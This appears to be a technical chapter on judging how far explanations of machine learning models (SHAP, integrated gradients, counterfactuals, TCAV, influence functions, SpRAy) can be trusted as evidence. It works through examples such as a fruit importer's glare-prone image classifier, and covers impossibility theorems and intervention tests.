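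Two features can be added in two orders, so each score is the average of two contributions. In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ always adds 0, so the scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1, because it reveals the other, and the second adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. An auditor checking whether the model uses x₂ would conclude from the marginal scores that it does not and from the conditional scores that it does.

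Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a version of this example with features that are 0 or 1. They argue that the marginal scores are right because an explanation concerns how the inputs affect the model's output. Even if x₁ and x₂ never differ in the world, we can run the model with only x₂ changed, and the output stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in real data. Their linear model of diabetes progression gave zero weight to seven of its ten features, yet all seven received non-zero conditional scores. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it ignores.

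An auditor may also need to know whether predictions follow a feature that the model does not use. If x₂ is an applicant's race and x₁ is a postcode that reveals it, leaving race out of the model does not stop the predictions from following race. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that conditional scores can expose this. In the paper's test, a model of five-year mortality did not include body mass index, but body mass index still received a conditional score because it is correlated with features such as waist size.

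Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and two further experiments support them. In a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. They then simulated how patients respond to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes affecting the response, and trained a model to predict it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. An auditor can therefore use marginal scores to check which inputs a model uses, and conditional scores to check whether its predictions carry information about something the developers left out.

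Conditional scores require an estimate of how the absent features behave for every possible set of known features (1,024 sets for ten features), and few records match a given case exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the calculation uses only exact matches and no other record shares any of the case's values, every feature gets the same score whatever the model does. Researchers are still working on better estimates. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for scores averaged over many cases.

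*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that conditional scores also depend on which features the auditor lists. If the example had a third feature identical to the other two, each would score one third. With ten identical features, x₁ would score 0.1, although it would still be the only one the model used.

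Marginal scores depend on the model's predictions for inputs that may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the third is filled in independently, it almost never equals that product. Predictions for such inputs can produce extreme scores. Borgonovo and colleagues computed SHAP values for a model that predicts house prices around Boston in thousands of dollars. In one case, where the model predicted a price of 6.0 and the true price was 8.8, the local tax rate scored 448. The computation had combined that tax rate with features of very different areas, and one of the resulting predictions was about −1,000.

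A validation report therefore needs to specify which version of SHAP it uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as conditional but proposed computing them by assuming that features are independent, which yields marginal values. Asking users which version they prefer will not determine which one to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to the version that fills in every absent feature separately and so creates the most unrealistic inputs.

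### Gradients and the choice of baseline

For a neural network, software can quickly compute the *gradient*, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. A map of the gradients shows which pixels the output is sensitive to, so the fruit importer could use one to check whether the model responds to the glare.

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Take a model whose output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, because a slight change makes no difference, although the output is at its maximum only because x is high. *Integrated gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by accumulating gradients along a straight line from a reference input, the *baseline* x′, to the actual input x:

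IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way to x = 3 and 0 after that, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. With a baseline of 2, the gradient is 0 throughout, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, because raising x from 0 to 3 changes the output and raising it from 2 to 3 does not. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear what comparison the scores describe.

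A badly chosen baseline can hide what the evaluator is looking for. The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. If the importer used a white image as the baseline, pure white glare would score zero even if the model relied entirely on it. A black baseline, a common choice, would likewise give black mould a score of zero.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 photographs by scoring how well the attributions identify the pixels that affect the prediction. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

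One response is to average the results over many baselines drawn from the data, as *FRInGe* (2026) describes. Another is to choose a baseline that fits the question. To explain why a model found a tumour in a tissue slide, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baseline from slides without tumours. By the same reasoning, the importer's best baseline would be a photograph of the same crate without the flash.

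### Missingness bias

Removing part of an input can affect a model in ways unrelated to the information removed. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out regions that did not matter for the diagnosis changed the model's prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

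This systematic shift is called *missingness bias*, and it distorts any attribution that depends on removing features. If blacking out any region pushes the model towards "healthy", every region, including empty background, will seem to be evidence of a tumour, because the scores partly measure the effect of the black squares themselves.

To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the model predicts each class before and after removing random parts of the inputs:

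bias = Σ q(c) × ln( q(c) / p(c) )

The sum runs over the classes c, where p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of altered inputs that it assigns to c. Suppose a two-class model labels half of the intact scans "healthy" and 80% of the altered ones. The bias is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the shares had stayed the same, the bias would be zero, even if the model had made errors on individual scans that cancelled out.

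Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the bias by leaving the model unchanged and training a small linear adjustment to its class scores, so that its prediction for an altered input matches its original prediction for the intact one. In tests on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this consistently reduced the bias, and often did better than retraining the whole model on altered inputs. On the brain scans, it also improved the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP. Simpler remedies were less reliable. Filling gaps with average values gave mixed results, and on two tabular datasets a popular tree-based method's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

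The correction itself assumes that the prediction should stay the same whatever is removed. When the black squares cover the tumour, "healthy" may be a reasonable answer, but the adjustment is still trained to prevent it. The resulting explanation also describes the adjusted model, so an organisation that releases the original model has checked a different system from the one it uses.

### Counterfactual explanations

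To find a counterfactual explanation for an applicant whom a lender's model has refused, a program searches for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x and reaches t, the score needed for approval:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

The evaluator has to choose d, the measure of distance. Suppose the applicant is 0.6 points short, each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.05 points, and each fewer missed payment adds 0.3. Either $12,000 more income or two fewer missed payments would be enough. To compare them, analysts often divide each change by how much the feature typically varies. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and missed payments by one, the two changes count as 0.6 and 2, so the program reports the income change because it is smaller. If incomes vary by only $5,000, the income change counts as 2.4, and the program reports the missed payments instead, even though the model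 and the applicant are the same.

Counterfactuals are a good way to test whether a decision can depend on something that should be irrelevant. A single example in which changing only the postcode turns a refusal into an approval proves that the model is sensitive to postcode. The example is less useful if the changed input is unrealistic. For example, a program that changes features one by one may propose an applicant with a higher income but the same tax payments. According to Bhatt and colleagues, finding realistic counterfactuals is difficult, and many existing techniques use crude approximations or return the nearest training record with the other outcome.

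### Concept tests and influential training examples

To test for glare with TCAV, the importer trains a linear classifier to separate photographs with glare from a comparison set without it, based on the activity of one layer of the network. The direction that leads most directly from the comparison side to the glare side, v, represents the concept. For each photograph of a spoiled crate, the importer computes

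sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the layer's activity and h is the part of the network that turns this activity into a score for "spoiled". The result is positive if a small step towards glare would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive result, so 900 out of 1,000 gives 0.9. Repeating the procedure with random photographs in place of the glare set shows what scores arise by chance.

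This tests the assumption that glare does not make the model more likely to predict spoilage, without anyone having to mark the glare in each image. It takes for granted that the layer represents glare as a single direction and that the two sets of photographs differ only in glare. The importer's own photographs would not meet the second condition, because nearly all of those with glare show spoiled crates, so v could just as well represent mould. Photographing the same crates with and without a flash would solve this. The score also does not measure the size of the effect, so a tiny effect in every photograph gives a perfect 1.0.

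Influence functions estimate what would happen to the model's error on a case, z*, if a training example, z, counted for slightly more:

influence of z on z* = −∇L(z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error on an example, and the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ∇L(z) describes how the error on the example z changes as the parameters change. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training error, converts this gradient into the example's effect on the parameters. ∇L(z*) converts that effect into a change in the error on the case z*.

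An evaluator can use this to test process assumptions, above all that the labels are correct, by looking for labelling mistakes among the most influential examples behind a wrong prediction. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the total error is at a minimum and curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of large neural networks. It also considers one example at a time. The importer's model learned the glare rule from many flash photographs of spoiled crates and would have learned it without any one of them, so each photograph may have almost no influence, although together they caused the fault.

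### Models readable by design

A model that people can read requires none of these choices. In an additive model such as the one for pneumonia, each curve shows a feature's actual contribution to the prediction, so nobody has to remove or fill in anything to find it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, because if the two always agreed, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a borrower's debts, she finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well. She therefore proposes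 that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well.

Good evidence supports her claim about accuracy on data of this kind. The additive pneumonia model was at least as accurate as a random forest on the same patients. On the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues, who include Rudin, found that a linear regression with a term for every pair of features explained about 92% of the variation in prices, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest.

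Critics reply that much of modern AI works on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing and large neural networks perform far better than scorecards. Rudin answers that people can build readable structure into such networks, for example by having them compare parts of an image with typical examples, but this is harder than fitting an additive model. Even a simple formula can have too many terms to follow. The Boston regression has 13 features, which form 78 pairs, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. A simple form also does not protect a model from misleading attributions, since the tax score of 448 came from the same regression.

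People can also draw wrong conclusions from a readable model when its features are correlated. Chen and colleagues discuss the Lasso, a method for fitting linear models that sets many weights to zero. It tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group, and a reader may conclude that the others have no connection with the outcome. A related method, the Elastic Net, spreads the weight over the group.

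If x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, the formulas x₁, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ make identical predictions on those data. Someone who reads the third formula may believe that x₂ lowers the outcome, though the data contain no evidence of that. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, however, the formulas predict 1, 0.5 and 2. A reader can see which formula the model uses and work out what it will predict, but cannot tell from these data which prediction is right.

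## When an explanation is evidence about an assumption

Suppose the fruit importer's model is a neural network, so nobody can read its rule directly. The importer picks 50 photographs at random, computes a heat map for each, and finds that 45 of the maps highlight glare. The importer had assumed that lighting does not affect the model's answers, and now concludes that this is false. The conclusion depends on five premises:

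1. The heat maps identify a definite feature, the glare.
2. They are faithful for this model and these photographs.
3. The pattern holds for photographs that nobody examined.
4. The person reading the maps has understood them.
5. Relying on glare breaks the assumption as the importer stated it.

Any of these five can be false without changing the heat maps. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 59%.

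### How each premise can fail

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not which property of that part mattered. The patch with the glare may also contain wet skin or a bruise. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attributions for networks that read electrocardiograms, describes the same ambiguity in medicine. When a map highlights the T-wave, the last bump of each heartbeat, the network may be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing. To find out which, an evaluator has to vary one property at a time, for example by making the wave taller without moving it.

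The map may also be unfaithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper cites similar results from attributions, probes and even some causal analyses, which have produced plausible explanations of neural networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

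The importer can check for this with little computation by making the same heat maps for copies of the network with randomised weights. If those maps highlight the glare just as strongly, they probably do so because glare is bright, and they reveal nothing about what the model learned. If the trained network were no different from 20 random copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of producing a stronger result than all of them. Passing this check does not prove that the map is faithful, but failing it is a good reason to discard the map.

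An outside auditor may be unable to check whether explanations are faithful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who receives only a model's decisions on individual cases and the explanation for each. With many features, each explanation usually applies to such a small region around its case that this auditor cannot verify the explanation in practice. The paper concludes that auditors need access to more information, such as the model's parameters or training data.

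The next risk is that the pattern does not extend to other cases. Because the importer chose the photographs at random, we can estimate from the 45 out of 50 that, at 95% confidence, between about 78% and 97% of heat maps for similar photographs would highlight glare. But the heat maps do not show how the model would answer if the glare were absent.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what an explanation of one case can reveal about a model's predictions on others. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone left open. For decision trees of unlimited depth, even exact SHAP values are uninformative, because such a tree can put any finite set of other cases in tiny regions of their own and give them any predictions without changing the SHAP values of the explained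 case. Collecting more explanations does not help, however many there are. But if the reader knows the tree has only a few levels, SHAP values become informative, because the tree has too few regions to fit every pattern.

A counterfactual, meaning an altered input that changes the decision, is uninformative for very flexible models because the inputs nearest to it may still get the original decision. But if a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest one to the original input, it is informative, because every input closer to the original must get the original decision. The search programs people use in practice rarely give this guarantee.

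These results concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging. The results show why an explanation is stronger evidence when the model's complexity has a known limit.

Retraining a model can change its explanations. In *Signal or noise?*, networks that differed only in their random seed all performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged 0.52.

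Readers also misread explanations. Someone may take a bright patch to mean that glare makes the model more likely to answer "spoiled", when the map shows only the size of an effect, not its direction. One way to catch this mistake is to ask the reader to predict the model's answers on a few altered photographs before seeing those answers.

Finally, a model can rely on a surprising feature without breaking any assumption that matters. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses *suppressor variables*, which are not themselves associated with the outcome but help a model interpret a feature that is. Suppose that healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that a disease adds 20 and is equally common at every age. A reading of 130 is then normal for a 60-year-old but indicates disease in a 20-year-old. A good model has to subtract half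 the age from the reading, so a faithful attribution can give age a high score even though age alone does not predict the disease.

A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might reject the model because of this score, or remove age and make the model worse. Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressors. They add that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, may likewise mean the model is using it to remove irrelevant variation from other features.

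Whether reliance on age breaks an assumption therefore depends on how the assumption is worded. It breaks "age does not enter the calculation" but not "the model does not treat older people as more likely to be ill". To decide which wording matters, the doctor needs to know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related. Correcting for age also requires assuming that blood pressure rises with age in the same way among new patients.

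### How much a flag should change the probability

Because the premises are rarely certain, it helps to treat an explanation as evidence that makes a fault more or less probable. Suppose that 10% of an organisation's models have a certain fault, and that an evaluator reading explanations flags 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
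|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| All | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

The evaluator flags 330 models, including 60 of the 100 faulty ones. The other 270 flags are false alarms, so a flag raises the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 18%. Of the 670 unflagged models, 40 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 6%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

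odds after the result = odds before × P(result if faulty) / P(result if sound)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. It is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for a flag and 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for a clean result. Even a striking explanation has a ratio of 1, and so provides no evidence, if it looks equally suspicious for faulty and sound models.

The probability of a fault after a flag also depends on the starting probability. The same flag would raise it from 1% to 2% if 1% of models had the fault, and from 50% to 67% if half of them did.

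A second explanation adds less evidence than it may seem to. Two flags from independent methods would have a combined ratio of 4 and raise the probability from 10% to 31%. But if both methods work by covering parts of a photograph with grey squares, they can make the same mistake, and the second flag then partly repeats the first.

Searching for anything odd also weakens the evidence, as it did with the salmon. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 features and each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious in a sound model. If these chances are independent, 64% of sound models will have at least one that looks suspicious. The evaluator should record how many features they examined, or name the suspect feature in advance.

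The rates in this example are invented. Researchers estimate real rates by planting known faults in some models and measuring how often explanations lead people to flag those models, and how often they lead people to flag models without the faults. An organisation that has no idea of either rate cannot tell how much a flag should change its beliefs.

### The impossibility theorems

The best-known mathematical results on what attributions can reveal come from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). They concern attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of reference cases, called the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each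 feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The question is how the model's output would change if one feature of a particular case changed. For example, a lender may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default. Suppose the risk depends only on income, the applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline consists of four past applicants. Here are four possible models, with risks in percent:

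| Model | $20,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 (applicant) | $55,000 | $80,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0 |

The score is the applicant's risk minus the average of the four others. It is 10 − 6 = 4 for models A, B and C, even though risk near the applicant rises with income in A, falls in B and stays the same in C. Models A and D behave identically near the applicant, but D scores zero because the two models differ for people who earn $20,000 or $80,000. D's score therefore does not mean that income has no effect on this applicant's risk.

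Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such examples exist for any behaviour near the case and any score. They then consider someone who uses the score to choose between two hypotheses, such as "risk rises with income here" and "risk falls with income here". For each hypothesis, they take the person's lowest probability of answering correctly across all models for which that hypothesis is true. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves, so in the worst case the score is no better than a guess.

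The theorem applies only if the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question and the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and for them the scores correctly show the direction of an effect.

The theorem also does not cover every method. It does not apply to the gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on distant cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. The theorem also does not mean that SHAP values are miscalculated. In the table, 4 correctly measures how far the applicant's risk is above the average, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a different question.

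Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that attributions also fail outside the worst case. In a very simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and used attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets.

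The image results are less relevant to an evaluator because each feature was a single pixel, while the importer cares about a whole patch of glare. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to score such a patch as a group. It proves that scores for groups of features can represent some very simple functions of correlated features that separate scores cannot.

The theorem does not rule out a useful detection rate, because it covers every model in a flexible family, while the likelihood calculation covers only the models an organisation actually trains. Among those, explanations might well flag 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. Such rates have to be measured, because they cannot be derived from the mathematical properties of SHAP.

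The theorem does not apply to a direct test, because the test does not use the score. The lender can change the applicant's income to $55,000 and run the model again. The predicted risk becomes 11% under model A, 9% under model B and 10% under model C, so one extra prediction distinguishes the three models.

Several predictions may be necessary if the output could change anywhere within a range. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for a test that tries n random values of a feature. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the test detects an effect of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

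1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and it never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five predictions give a probability of about 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 predictions. That is affordable for a model that runs in milliseconds, but testing every possible combination of a thousand pixels is not.

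Explanations can reduce this effort by showing auditors where to look. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) designs audits that use explanations to find out whether a model is sensitive to a given feature, and finds counterfactuals extremely helpful for linear classifiers. This works only for properties that an auditor could, in principle, establish by querying the model.

### What an explanation is worth to an ideal reasoner

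Even a well-measured explanation is only worth having if it could change a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this the basis for evaluating explanations. A decision-maker chooses an action a without knowing the state s, which is the fact that matters, and receives a utility u(a, s). An ideal reasoner who sees a signal V, such as an explanation, picks the best action for each value v that the signal can take. On average, this achieves

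R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

where the outer average is over the values of v. Without the signal, the reasoner has to pick one action for every case and achieves R(∅). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

Suppose that releasing a faulty model costs $100,000, and that a thorough check costs $12,000 and always finds and removes the fault. Without an explanation, releasing a model unchecked costs $10,000 on average, because 10% of models are faulty, so the organisation should skip the check. With the explanation, the evaluator flags 60% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. The organisation should then check the flagged models, which would cost about $18,000 each on average if released unchecked, and release the rest. Since 33% of all models are flagged and 4% are faulty but unflagged, the average cost falls to 0.33 × $12,000 + 0.04 × $100,000 = $7,960, and the explanation is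 worth $2,040 per model. If the check cost $20,000, the organisation would release every model whatever the explanation showed, so the explanation would be worth nothing.

Guo and colleagues prove that if an explanation is a fixed function of the model's inputs and prediction, it has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both.

Consider a physician who has to decide on a biopsy and has an X-ray x, a model's prediction ŷ and a heat map z. The unknown state is whether the patient has the disease. Once x and ŷ are known, the heat map can take only one form, and it is the same whether the patient is ill or healthy:

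P(z | x, ŷ, ill) = P(z | x, ŷ, healthy) = 1

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the heat map should not change the physician's estimate. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing if the physician has all the information the model used and knows exactly how that information relates to the disease.

No real physician is in that position, so a heat map may help by drawing attention to something in the X-ray that the physician could have seen but missed. Guo and colleagues use the ideal reasoner to set an upper limit on improvement. If even perfect use of the X-ray would barely improve the decision, there is little reason to expect an explanation to help. They recommend first checking how much improvement is possible, then how much of it people already achieve without help, and finally how much people improve when they receive the explanation.

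The proof does not apply when the unknown is a property of the model. Suppose the importer has received one of two networks, with equal probability. One detects mould and the other detects glare. A photograph shows a mouldy crate with glare, and both networks would label it "spoiled", so the photograph and the answer leave the probability of each network at 50%. A faithful heat map would highlight the mould for one network and the glare for the other, so it would show which network the importer has. The likelihood ratio is no longer 1 because z now depends on the network as well as the photograph and the answer.

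One experiment by Guo and colleagues is of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly chose one of the two to continue each test text. The task was to decide which model had written the continuation. The explanations listed active features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate patterns. Because the choice was random, the test text alone gave no evidence of which model was used. That evidence had to come from the continuation or the explanation, and two models can write the same continuation with different internal activity.

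Guo and colleagues use the ceiling from their general result in this experiment, although the condition it requires does not hold. Their estimates suggest that three features carried nearly all the available information. Another language model, which stood in for human auditors, became 4 percentage points more accurate when given five features but did not improve when given only one.

An explanation can therefore be evidence about a model's assumptions even though an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it about the patient or the crate. An auditor with the model's parameters and unlimited computing power could work out every explanation, and so would learn nothing from being given one. But an auditor with less time or access can learn something new from an explanation or avoid a long search.

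### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim is *falsifiable* if some test could prove it wrong. It is *reproducible* if repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the finding holds under small changes. It is *predictive* if it specifies how the model will behave in untested conditions.

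Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here and the English gives none, so the masculine translation is valid. But the model may have chosen it because it associates doctors with men. You can't tell from a single output whether it did, and an accuracy metric would count the translation as correct.

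Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever a sentence is about a doctor and that causes the model to write the masculine "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case it is only expressing a gender given in the sentence. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the training data or similar sentences, no matter how many times they repeat the analysis.

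Lee and colleagues argue that only a difference in what the interpretations predict for new kinds of sentences can decide between them. A few test sentences make the difference clear:

| Test sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is the man. | Active | Active |
| The doctor is the woman. | Active | Inactive |
| The baker is the man. | Inactive | Active |

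The first sentence doesn't distinguish between the two interpretations, because both predict the same result. Each of the other two sentences can prove one interpretation wrong. If the neuron is active for all three, both simple interpretations are false, and the neuron may respond to anyone who is a doctor or a man.

What a neuron detects matters to anyone who wants to correct the model. Suppressing a neuron that detects doctors might remove a bias, but suppressing one that detects men could make the model mistranslate sentences that state a man's gender.

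Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Probes do best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which predict expert-chosen concepts and then base their answer on them, are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention maps, which show how strongly a language model weights each word, fail all three.

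These grades are judgements, and they may be too strict about methods and too lenient about users. The importer can use a heat map to make a claim that meets the standards, for example that retaking the photograph without a flash will change the model's answer for at least half of the sound crates it rejects. Someone can also use a well-regarded probe to support a claim that is too vague to be proved wrong.

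### Testing the hypothesis with an intervention

The practical rule is to use an explanation to propose a hypothesis and an intervention to test it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. The importer can look through heat maps freely for anything suspicious, but should test any suspicion on crates that did not contribute to it.

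The importer could photograph 200 new crates twice, once with a flash and once without. If the model relies on glare, its answer for many sound crates should change from "sound" to "spoiled" when the flash is on. Photographing some crates twice without a flash would show how often the answer changes for unrelated reasons, such as a slight movement of the camera. Using real photographs avoids missingness bias.

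Suppose a test like this is positive for 95% of faulty models and 2% of sound ones, whether or not an explanation has flagged them. For a flagged model, a positive result raises the probability of a fault from 18% to 91%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1%. Without any explanation, a positive result would have raised the probability from 10% to 84%. The intervention therefore provides nearly all the evidence. The heat maps were useful because they suggested testing the flash, out of everything the importer could have varied.

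Interventions can mislead too, especially when a model can reach the same answer in several ways. A flash produces hard shadows as well as glare. If either is enough for the model to answer "spoiled", painting out the glare will change nothing, and the importer may wrongly conclude that the flash is harmless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem inside neural networks, where researchers disable one component and others compensate for it. Turning off the flash removes both effects, so the paired photographs would show that the model depends on the flash, but not which effect it uses. To learn that, the importer would have to remove the glare and the shadows separately and then together.

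## Finding and correcting shortcuts before deployment

The fruit importer came to suspect glare after looking at 50 heat maps, and could test the suspicion by photographing crates with and without a flash. A team that checks a model before release can follow the same course on a larger scale, with a repair at the end:

1. Compute explanations for many cases, if possible for all the test data.
2. Group similar explanations, so that one person can review a few examples of each kind.
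3. State a hypothesis about any cue that looks wrong.
4. Test the hypothesis by changing the cue, or by running the model on data from elsewhere.
5. Correct the data or the model.
6. Test again, especially on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the facial expressions of the people questioning him, and that he could not answer when he could not see a face. Hiding the face was an intervention because it removed the cue without changing the question.

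### Grouping explanations with SpRAy

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) because reading heat maps one at a time is too slow for a large dataset. SpRAy starts from an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output, such as its score for "horse", among the pixels. LRP works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

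Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here R is a neuron's share, zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer, and k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. If a neuron with a share of 6 received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, LRP passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The pixels' scores add up to the output.

SpRAy then has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for every image of interest, for example every photograph of a horse.
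2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it statistically easier.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and use these similarities to sort them into groups (spectral clustering).
4. Work out how many groups are clearly separate, and show them to a person.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, spell out the calculation in the third step. One way to score the similarity of two heat maps, hᵢ and hⱼ, is

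sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The scores form a matrix S, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row. The program then computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of well-separated groups, so the analyst looks for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next, the *eigengap*.

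In a simple example, two heat maps highlight the lower left corner and two highlight a horse. The similarity is 1 within each pair (and between each map and itself) and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups.

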